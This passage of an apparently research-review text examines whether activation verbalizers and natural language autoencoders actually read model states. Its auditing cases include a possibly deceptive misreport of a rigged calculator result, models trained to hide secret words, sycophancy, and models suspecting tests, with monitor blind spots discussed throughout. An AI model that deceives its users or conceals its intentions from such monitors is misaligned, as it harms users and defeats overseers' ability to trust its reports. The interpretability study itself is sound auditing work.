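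However, a model answering a follow-up question still has some access to its earlier states, because it caches vectors for every position in the text and later attention steps read them. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can use this cache to report on an earlier state. They added a concept's vector to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, during a prewritten first exchange. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text contained no clue, so the model could detect the injection only through the cache.

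The probability of answering "yes" to a plain question was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The signal was strongest a few layers before the end and then faded, so the model's answer understated what it had detected. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. A follow-up answer can therefore depend on the earlier state, but the prompt strongly affects whether it does, and a "no" is weak evidence that nothing was there.

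Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that a single activation gives the verbalizer less material for new inferences. This is plausible near the start of a text but less convincing at the end of a long transcript, because by then attention may have gathered many of the cues into one vector.

Verbalizers that read several positions, such as Karvonen and colleagues' oracles and Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA, lose more of this advantage. They can combine two cues that the target model never combined, which is the same error that the follow-up question can cause. When Bazzani and Mossing added the earlier positions, the NLA got better at dating books from a passage, while its other scores hardly changed. Clues to a book's period are scattered through the text, so the verbalizer may have combined some of them itself.

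The two approaches can also be combined. *Eliciting Hidden Knowledge from Monitors with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bowkis and Africa, 2026) found that descriptions taken from a monitoring model at arbitrary tokens mostly concern the local text, while those taken as it answers a follow-up question are at least as informative about cheating. The latter are concurrent with the model's answer, not with its first reading of the transcript.

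### One layer and one position

A description of one activation covers a tiny part of the computation. A Claude NLA generates around 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors therefore have to choose which positions to read. Reading a series of positions lets them see when a piece of content first appears, which helped to explain two odd behaviours of Claude Opus 4.6.

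### The rigged calculator

Before releasing the model, researchers at Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. They told the model that the user could not see the tool's output and instructed it to report results accurately. The model reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the discrepancy. It might have been deceiving the user, or it might have worked out 491 itself and ignored the tool's answer.

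Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the NLA descriptions at the misreported answer, "491", but not at the tokens before it. Anthropic's system card, the safety report published with the model, reports these references at the token after "491". Either way, the references appear after the model chose its answer, because a language model chooses each token using the activations at the previous position and only then processes that token as input. The activation at "491" therefore cannot have helped select "491".

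| Point in the transcript | NLA descriptions | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The model works out 491 in advance | "Ends in 91" is active |
| The tool's output | No reference to deception | "Ends in 92" is active |
| Just before the answer | No reference to deception | The model draws on both, more strongly on "ends in 91" |
| The answer and the token after it | References to deception | Deception features are active after the answer |

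This timing suggests that the model registered a mismatch after giving its answer, whereas a plan to deceive would have had to exist earlier. But the lack of earlier references is weak evidence against such a plan on its own, because the NLA could have missed it or the plan could have been in another layer.

The researchers therefore checked the case with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One carried forward the tool's 492, and the other, which was stronger, carried forward the answer the model had computed while reading the question, before it called the tool. This explains the "491" without assuming any intention to deceive, although an attribution graph can miss influences that the features do not capture.

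A reader who ignored where each description came from in the text could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. One description, taken at the token after "491", was "the assistant is attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". But 491 was the right answer, and only the statement about the tool was false. "Attempting" also suggests a plan still under way, when the model had already written the number.

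### A reply in Russian

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. One was a message from a distressed user that began "Mom is sleeping in the next room" and later mentioned vodka, which seems the obvious cause of the Russian reply.

The NLA descriptions rule out "vodka" as the origin of the idea. Anthropic reports that the description at "next", the sixth word, already read "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", the tenth word, another described broken English that was probably a translation from Russian. "Vodka" is the thirteenth word, so it cannot have affected either activation. Asking the model afterwards could not have established this, because it could then have reasoned from both "vodka" and its own Russian reply. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

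Taken literally, the first description is false, since the text opens in English. The verbalizer could also have recovered the six English words from the activation and added "Russian" itself. It started out as an early version of the same model, so it may have had the same tendency to take users for Russian speakers. But a sparse autoencoder feature for Russia also became active at "next". A sparse autoencoder is much simpler and has little capacity to guess, so this is good evidence that the activation represented the idea.

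The researchers then searched the activation descriptions from five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. References to the language of the reply appeared long before the model began writing in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. Because the references appeared so early and with so little prompting, the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They later found such examples. The timing alone would not have shown that the early representation influenced the reply.

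### Earlier and later layers

Token positions show the order of events across a text, and layers show the order within a single token. In a 2026 test, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to answer competition maths problems without writing out any working. The researchers used an NLA to describe its activations at the last token before the answer. One problem asked how many diagonals an octagon has. A polygon with n corners has n(n − 3)/2 diagonals, so the answer is 8 × 5/2 = 20, which Gemma gave. The formula appeared in the description at layer 38 and the answer in the description at layer 39.

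We would expect that order if Gemma used the formula, but a gap of one layer on one problem is only weak evidence that it did. If Gemma had instead recalled that an octagon has 20 diagonals, the answer might well have appeared first. But Gemma could also have recalled the formula without using it. And because the NLA was trained to read layer 41, it may have missed an answer that was already present at layer 38.

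The layer also affects whether a wrong description counts as an error. The researchers trained simple probes on limited data to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80% of the time. At layer 41, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. This suggests the model often hasn't determined its output by the layer the NLA reads, although the answer may be present in a form simple probes cannot detect.

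On one problem, the description pointed to 11, the correct answer, but Gemma wrote 19. The description may have been accurate for layer 41, and the model may have made its mistake afterwards. The verbalizer may instead have recovered the problem from the activation and solved it itself.

An activation can also come from too late a layer. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and applied it to versions of the model that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. For six of the words, including "moon" and "flag", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. It also described a concept injected at layer 12 more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. The NLA had never trained on those earlier layers, so the information must have been considerably easier to read there. The choice of layer also mattered in Fraser-Taliente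 and colleagues' auditing test.

### What silence at one position shows

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how often descriptions leave out what an auditor is looking for. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, covering every position in transcripts that contained hostile instructions, lies or secret words. A language model then judged whether each description was about what the auditor was looking for. On three of the four datasets, descriptions were relevant at only about 1% to 30% of positions. When a model was hiding a word throughout the transcript, the descriptions named it at 14% to 27% of positions.

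If a fraction p of a transcript's positions would reveal something, and an auditor reads n positions at random, the chance of missing it is about

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, reading one position misses it 80% of the time, and reading eight positions misses it 17% of the time. With p = 0.01, even reading 50 positions misses it about 60% of the time.

Auditors can improve these odds by choosing positions well, but the best choice depends on what they are looking for. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned the secret word mostly at the start of the model's reply. When the model had invented a fact, descriptions were about equally likely to mention the invention anywhere in the invented passage. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple method to rank positions using the structure of the chat, such as who is speaking and how far along a token is. For secret words, reading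 the top 5% of positions found at least one relevant description 96% as often as reading them all, compared with 59% for positions chosen at random. For lies, the method's figure was only 81%. These figures count relevant descriptions, whether or not they are true.

Even at a well-chosen position, the verbalizer may leave out information that the activation contains. Bazzani and Mossing found that, late in training, their NLAs became worse at revealing a book's period and plausible methods for maths problems, even as reconstruction improved. They suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have crowded this information out.

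When a description omits some content, the omission is stronger evidence that the content was absent if the same verbalizer mentions it at a nearby token. In the calculator case, the NLA mentioned deception at the answer, so it could express the idea. Its omission of deception just before the answer is therefore some evidence against a plan to deceive at the layer it was reading. This is still far from proof, since descriptions in a blackmail test omitted the model's suspicion of being tested even at tokens right next to where the model had written it down. The attribution graph is stronger evidence against a plan to deceive, because it identified another source for "491".

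## Direct access: reading the activation or guessing from the input

A verbalizer has direct access to a state when it reads the content of its report from the activation, instead of inferring it from the situation or from general knowledge. Even when the activation comes from the right moment, the verbalizer can produce the same report without direct access in two ways. It can use the activation to recover the text the target model read and then answer from that text, which is called text inversion, or it can answer from its own knowledge.

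Verbalizers often combine the two routes. A verbalizer that has to name a dish's country of origin might recover only the word "paella" from the activation and supply "Spain" from its own training. The answer is correct, but it would have been the same if the target model did not encode where paella comes from.

### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the usual benchmarks for verbalizers require activations. They used six kinds of facts from earlier evaluations, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, served as both target and verbalizer. Patchscopes read one activation at a time, while a verbalizer trained on the LatentQA questions read the activations of the whole text. In the input-only control, the same model received the text and the question but no activations, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who judged from a description alone. The researchers counted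 an answer as correct if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

| Fact to name | Examples | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Input-only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's maker | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
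| A star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average of the six | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Patchscopes came last even though it had 32 attempts at each question, one for every layer of the verbalizer. Its average score was also unstable, rising from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel. With Ministral 8B, another open model, the control beat both methods, averaging 0.68 against 0.61 for the trained verbalizer and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

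The averages for Llama are equal, but the trained verbalizer did significantly better than the control on the two sports tasks, which have the most examples. If every example counted equally, the verbalizer would lead by about 0.71 to 0.66. This small lead may come from its shorter answers, since the control tends to write more and may not reach the point within 20 tokens.

Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer can do well on these tasks without privileged information, and the control clearly supports this. Their further claim, that a verbalizer with such information should have beaten the control, doesn't follow. If the target's activations encode the wrong currency for a country, a verbalizer that reads them perfectly will report that currency and be marked wrong. Its score therefore cannot be much higher than the target's own. The control is a copy of the target, so it computes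 essentially the same activations when it reads the text. We would expect a tie at 0.64 whether the verbalizer had perfect access to the target's activations or none.

### Recovering the text

To test whether text inversion was possible, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the target's input from its activations at layer 15. From the activations of every token, these models recovered the text almost word for word, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. From a single activation, they scored only 6 to 13. For example, the models reproduced the phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" exactly from all its activations, but from one activation they produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", which has the right kind of event and the right year but the wrong stadium.

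Another copy of Llama then answered the benchmark questions from the recovered text. It averaged 0.64, the same as the trained verbalizer, when the text was recovered from all the activations, and about 0.3 when the text was recovered from one. Patchscopes scored about 0.1 when it also had a single activation from layer 15 and a single attempt.

Text inversion is therefore enough to explain the benchmark scores, although the experiment doesn't establish that verbalizers work this way. The risk that they do is greatest for verbalizers that read activations from a whole passage. A natural language autoencoder that reads one activation would recover exact names and numbers less reliably, but it might still recover enough of the topic to write a plausible description.

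The question can also supply the answer. In one example, the target had read about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the trained verbalizer agreed with a prompt stating that the official currency must be the shekel. When the prompt only tentatively suggested the forint, the verbalizer corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* guards against this by using two models. The first reconstructs the text from an activation without seeing any question, and the second answers from the reconstruction alone. However, the first model learns to reproduce the input, so the method is better suited to claims about the input than to claims about how the target interpreted it.

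### Facts that only the target has learned

A stronger test uses facts that only the target was trained on. Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people. They then gave the target a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the verbalizer had to use the target's activations to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

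This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the facts fit the name, so a model can often guess them. The second shuffles the same facts among the people, and the third invents the names and most of the facts. The scores below are for each person's country, again with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Example of what the target learned | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Input-only control |
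|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the fantasy version, both methods scored zero for all six attributes. The target model scored between 0.50 and 0.92 when asked about the same people, so it had learned most of the facts.

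The original version also shows why beating the control is not enough to establish direct access. With Ministral, the trained verbalizer named the right country every time and the control did so 3% of the time, but the control mostly refused to answer or filled the 20-token limit with chat. When the facts were shuffled, the verbalizer's score fell to 0.01.

Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled version for sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), but some of this could be guessing, since there are few common sports and board games and Patchscopes had 32 attempts. A model without activations scored 0.19 on both with the same number of attempts.

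On the shuffled version, the verbalizer gave the country that originally went with the name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the verbalizer was using its own knowledge. That is a reasonable explanation, but the target was an ordinary Llama model before it learned that Mohammad Aziz was French. Its activation may still link the name to Pakistan, and the verbalizer may have read that link. Either way, an auditor would not have found out what the target had learned about him.

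The researchers also tried the reverse. They trained the verbalizer on a larger fantasy dataset and had it describe activations from a plain Llama model that had not been trained on any of that data. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations should have scored zero. This one averaged 0.27 across the six attributes, slightly more than the 0.24 it scored when the target had been trained on the facts. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because it had learned the possible values of each attribute and there were at most ten. But its answers were no more accurate when the target had been trained on the facts, so they are not evidence of what the target had learned.

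### What a score of zero leaves open

The zero on the fantasy version could mean either that verbalizers cannot read facts they have not already learned or that the activations did not contain the facts. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, and a fact appears in the activations only when the model retrieves it. The researchers confirmed that the target had learned the facts by using prompts such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", which call for a specific fact. But the activations came from "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which is unlikely to make the target retrieve his favourite food.

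A probe can help separate these explanations because it is too simple to store any facts about the people. On the larger fantasy dataset, Li and colleagues trained probes to pick out each attribute from the last activation of the "My name is" sentence. For people outside the training data, the probes were right about 25% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten equally common values, so the activations may have contained a little of the information. However, the probes had only 160 people to learn from, with 4,096 numbers per activation, and the fitting procedure ran for just five iterations, so a better probe might have found more. The result makes it doubtful that the facts were easy to read from the activations, but it doesn't show how many of the failures were caused by the verbalizer itself.

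A verbalizer can also take in information without reporting it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a secret word. In the clearest case, these oracles named the word 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model. Probes could still find the word inside the failing oracles.

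Bauer and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they tested whether an oracle could tell if a model's reasoning was sycophantic. The oracle was right only 50% of the time, which is chance, because it tended to answer "No" regardless of the activations. But information about sycophancy had reached the oracle, even though its one-word answers didn't show it. When one sycophantic case and one other case were picked at random, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

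Another problem with the fantasy version is that the verbalizer gets a point only if it writes words it has never seen, such as "Zephyrball". "An invented ball game" would score zero, even though it would describe the target's state fairly well.

### Oracles that recover some of the facts

Karvonen and colleagues got better results with their own version of the shuffled test. They trained targets on 100 people's biographies with the facts shuffled, and again took activations from "My name is" sentences. Oracles trained only on the original models then answered open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

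On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, it reached 35%. A name no longer predicts the facts, and many of the answers apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so some of the information behind the 35% probably came from the activations rather than from guessing.

This is consistent with the zeros on the fantasy version, because the answers here were real foods, sports and countries that the oracle could already name. The shuffled test is a closer comparison, and there Li and colleagues' trained verbalizer averaged under 4% across the six attributes. The broader training probably explains part of the difference on the open models, but not the result on Claude, where oracles with narrower training did about as well. The Claude oracles also used a different method of inserting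 activations, and the target may have stored the facts differently.

At 14% accuracy, six out of seven answers were still wrong, and here too the facts may often have been missing from the activations. The targets answered over 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where chance is 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, but they had too few examples of each answer to train a probe to check this. On the yes-or-no questions, some oracles were more accurate than the targets, which is hard to explain unless the activations held information that the targets failed to use.

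### Testing for text inversion

Bauer and colleagues' benchmark, AObench, includes a test for text inversion. It places the same words after two different contexts and gives the oracle only the activations over those shared words. For example, "She opened the letter and smiled" might follow a story about a job application or one about blackmail. In the target model, attention carries information from the earlier text into the later activations. An oracle that can recover only the words under the activations will give the same answer in both cases. If an oracle's answers differ meaningfully, it has used information beyond those words.

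The extra information could still be text, though. An oracle might recover the word "blackmail" from the earlier story and infer the rest. The test therefore rules out inversion of the shared words but not of the whole input.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 given only the last activation and 2.10 given the last 50. The second score was higher than that of Qwen3-8B itself, which was asked the same question and given the full text. The oracle's lead over this input-only control could reflect direct access, but it could also come from the oracle's training to answer questions about a model's state, which the control did not have.

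A fairer control would get the same training as the oracle but read text instead of activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and found that it performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't regard the result as strong evidence. As they point out, a copy of the target model that reads the text can compute the same activations internally. If this result held up, an auditor who already had the transcript would gain little from using the oracle as a monitor. The oracle could still help establish whether a particular activation contained certain information, which a model reading the text cannot do.

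### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

If verbalizers answered only from the text and general knowledge, it shouldn't matter much which model's activations they read. Barez and colleagues call the contrary view the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model used to interpret itself can reach internal information that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests a version of this hypothesis by training several models to explain the same target model.

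The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B as the target. Each explainer received a direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. A language model graded the descriptions against existing labels. The researchers then tested the explainers on full activations, which the explainers had not been trained on, and measured how well each description predicted where the activation's direction would be active. Both scores are out of 100.

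| Explainer | Dictionary directions | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no prior alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 |

This is good evidence that a trained verbalizer can read a vector. The explainers had no text or question from which to guess the answer, and the target's descriptions were much better than the label of the most similar direction seen in training. The experiment gives less support to the idea that a model is especially good at explaining itself. The target's predecessor did equally well, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly once the researchers trained a mapping between its activations and the target's, so the advantage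 came from having similar activations.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains the advantage in the same way. A model necessarily works in its own representational space, while a different model must first learn a translation. This explanation is a fair objection to calling the ability introspection in the psychological sense. It is not evidence against direct access, because a translation could only help an explainer that was using the vector.

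Two further experiments asked models to predict the results of interventions. The first replaced an activation in "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether and how the output would change. Qwen3-8B was right about itself 64% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 54% of the time. The second added a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question and asked what would happen without it. Qwen was right 83% of the time and Llama 58%. Qwen needed training to do this well, as it was right only 5% and 9% of the time on the two tasks without it.

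The larger gap, in the experiment with hints, is weaker evidence of access to internal states, because a copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer by working out how it would answer the question itself. *Introspective Interpretability* (Belinda Li, 2024) proposes a definition of privileged access meant to exclude this. A model must explain itself better than another model that has equal resources and access to the target's inputs and outputs, and so could run the same simulation. The Llama explainer had learned from Qwen's past results, but it had to predict new ones without running Qwen. It may have done worse partly because it answers multiple-choice questions differently from Qwen.

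Self-explanation doesn't have an advantage on every task, either. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predict that of other models.

Auditors therefore face a trade-off in choosing a verbalizer. A model closely related to the target is best at reading its activations. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer on Llama's activations, it scored no more than 0.20 on any of the six kinds of facts, though they say better training might help. But a closely related model also shares the target's knowledge and tendencies, so its guesses are the hardest to distinguish from actual readings of the activations.

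### Reasoning in a single forward pass

The problem is hardest when a model reasons without writing anything down. A forward pass is one run through the model's layers and produces one token. If the model works out an answer within a single pass, the intermediate steps exist only in the activations.

Researchers looked for such steps in the 2026 maths test that included the octagon problem. They used about 900 competition problems and natural language autoencoders for three open models, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without written working, Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. Many of the wrong answers may have been guesses, with no reasoning to describe, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of these.

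Instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it contained the model's answer, method and intermediate values, and whether these formed a coherent argument. The descriptions often mentioned the answer, but usually among other numbers, so a reader could seldom have picked it out. Some hinted at a method, but few contained coherent reasoning. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers across the full set, and only two descriptions gave a reasonably clear explanation of the mistake.

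One of the best descriptions concerned the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The slope is (9 + 5)/(6 + 1) = 14/7 = 2, and the description mentioned the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer 2. Gemma may have gone through these steps, but a verbalizer that had recovered only the problem and the answer could easily have filled them in.

The researchers tested this possibility by comparing the real descriptions with ones invented from the problem and the model's output, without the activation. If the real descriptions contained additional information about the model's reasoning, the reconstructor might be able to recover the activation more accurately from them. The real descriptions did no better than invented ones could reasonably do. Confabulation therefore remains a possible explanation for the apparent reasoning, but this result doesn't prove it. The reconstructions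 on these problems were too inaccurate to reveal a difference as small as one step in a calculation, so even a true account of the steps might not have improved them.

There is also some evidence that the verbalizer reads the activation directly. The descriptions rarely recovered a problem in mathematical detail, and the verbalizer can't calculate with numbers it doesn't have. In one problem, the task was to find how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 leaders would need at three bottles each. The description mentioned 15, the total number of people, which appears neither in the problem nor in the answer of 45. The 15 could be an intermediate value from the model's own calculation, but the verbalizer may have recovered more of the problem than it wrote down and done the addition itself.

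Mistakes should be more informative, because a verbalizer that solves the problem itself won't arrive at the target's wrong answer. One problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes. That number is 561, so the description explains the mistake. But Opus 4.7 guessed the same explanation from the problem and the wrong answer. When the researchers asked Gemma to invent ten descriptions from the same information, three mentioned Carmichael numbers. A verbalizer may therefore be able to explain even a strange mistake correctly without using the activation.

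An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer evidence of guessing. Given the activations over the problem text, it wrote out a solution even when the target model got the answer completely wrong, most likely because it had recovered the problem and solved it itself. Given only later activations, it produced descriptions that were less cluttered than the autoencoders', but it often wrote a coherent solution to a different problem, sometimes one with the same final answer. Some of these invented solutions misled the graders. One problem asked for the smallest number of teams of at most eight that 128 students could form, and the graders gave the oracle's confabulated solution the top mark for coherence.

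### Cases where the two models disagree

The oracle's correct solutions to problems that the target failed are revealing because the two models would answer differently. Li and colleagues propose making this the basis of a benchmark. Its questions would be ones on which the target and the verbalizer give different answers to the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it has probably read something from them. A simple measure of the effect is

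effect = P(target's answer | activations) − P(target's answer | text only)

where both probabilities are for the verbalizer. If both models know that paella is Spanish, the two terms might each be 0.9, and the effect is zero however well the verbalizer reads. If only the target believes that Mohammad Aziz is French, the second term is close to zero, and even a modest ability to read the activations becomes visible.

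The design has to ensure that the target is using the fact when the researcher saves the activation, which PersonaQA's "My name is" sentences do not do. The verbalizer also has to be able to express the answer, which the fantasy version made almost impossible.

A lesser-known experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to meeting both conditions. The text listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended "Their name is", so the target had to retrieve the name. The verbalizer had learned the same names but with the original attributes. When the target had also learned the original attributes, the verbalizer never produced any part of the right name. When the target had learned the shuffled attributes, the verbalizer produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, with the highest rates at the last layers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the prompt and to the models' shared parameters.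 But the prompt and the verbalizer were the same for both targets, and shared parameters may be what lets one model read another's activations. The result is modest, since the verbalizer did not recover full names, but it is hard to explain without some direct access.

Torrielli and colleagues compared three copies of a model, each trained to hide a different word. The copies read identical text, and one unchanged verbalizer described their activations, giving a different answer for each copy. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's knowledge can explain the differences, because both stayed the same. But each copy had been trained to hide one word throughout the conversation, and such a word is probably much easier to read from activations than a passing step in a calculation.

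## Reactivity: whether asking for a report changes the state

A verbalizer works from a saved copy of an activation, so its descriptions, accurate or not, cannot affect the run that produced the activation. Training the verbalizer doesn't change the target model either, because researchers hold the target's weights fixed. By contrast, asking a person to think aloud can change how they do a task, because they use the same mind for the task and the report.

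The protection against reactivity covers only the run that has already happened. Asking the target model for a report starts new computation, and developers who act on descriptions may change what later versions of the model reveal.

### Asking the target model itself

A question added at the end of a transcript can't alter earlier activations, but the reply may describe text that exists only because of the question. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature was high or low. The model has no direct access to this setting. When the temperature was low, it listed the typical features of high- and low-temperature text, then concluded from its "recent responses" that its temperature was relatively low. The answer was correct, but much of the evidence was text it had just written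 in reply, and anyone reading that text could have drawn the same conclusion.

Asking for a report before a task can change how a model does the task. Comșa and Shanahan also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a single prompt, for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. According to the account, Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan attributed this claim to imitation of human writers. The request for an account was also part of the input while Gemini wrote the poem, so it may have changed the poem. To test this, a researcher would need poems written without the request, which is the silent control that Russo and colleagues recommend for people.

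### Chain of thought as thinking aloud

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is part of the computation, because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one. Although it reads like someone thinking aloud, it is closer to doing long multiplication on paper. When people think aloud without explaining themselves, their accuracy stays the same on average, so psychologists can treat the words as a record of thinking that would have happened anyway.

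Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Llama-3.1-8B puzzles with several candidate answers. The model was right 18% of the time when it answered directly, which is chance, and 51% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Because the model doesn't solve these puzzles silently, its written reasoning can't be a record of a silent solution.

On other tasks, the reasoning makes much less difference. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted five models after each sentence of their reasoning and forced an immediate answer. The table shows how often this answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end.

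| Task | Answers that never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Maths problems with numeric answers | 8–31% |

The low figure for maths agrees with *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), which tested two small Qwen models on school-level word problems. On problems they eventually solved, the models could give the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. Safety decisions are more stable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that turning reasoning on left 70–97% of decisions to refuse or comply unchanged. The decisions that did change mostly made a model more compliant or more cautious overall, not better at handling both harmful and harmless requests. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that spurious figures influenced four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, about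 as much as a plausible method did, with or without written reasoning.

The activation from which the model produces its answer depends on every earlier token, so it will differ after a page of reasoning even if the answer is the same. Forcing the model to answer before it finishes reasoning is also a request for a report, and the model may settle on that answer only because it was interrupted.

Probes can predict a model's answer without interrupting its reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from their activations during reasoning. For comparison, another language model read the reasoning so far and judged whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start, well before the text indicated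 one. On harder graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probes and the model reading its text improved at about the same rate. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern across several families of models. The model often settles on an answer in a single step, and later steps leave its probability unchanged.

A probe may detect only the word that the model is about to write. Han and colleagues tested this at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong candidate. Their probes identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. On MMLU, with a different model and a different kind of probe, they could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate. Early commitment on MMLU is therefore probably real, but a successful probe alone doesn't show that a model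 has decided on its answer.

Written reasoning can also make answers worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested models on six tasks where verbal thinking harms people's performance, and found that step-by-step reasoning consistently harmed the models on three of them. In one of the three, the model had to judge whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned step by step, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed. Both models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

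Low reactivity in a model may mean that the written reasoning played no part in the decision, so it is less reassuring than in a person, whose thinking goes on with or without the words. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from activations whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite decision reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. Reasoning that does change the answer is better evidence of how the model reached it, but worse evidence of what the model does when it answers without writing out its reasoning. That limitation may not matter to an auditor if the deployed model always reasons in writing.

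### Training on what descriptions reveal

Developers audit models partly to decide what to release and what to change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future audits to check whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until its descriptions no longer mention tests, the descriptions won't show whether the model stopped suspecting tests or the verbalizer stopped detecting the suspicion. Correcting faulty training examples, as Anthropic could after tracing the Russian replies to them, carries less of this risk than rewarding clean descriptions, because it addresses a known cause.

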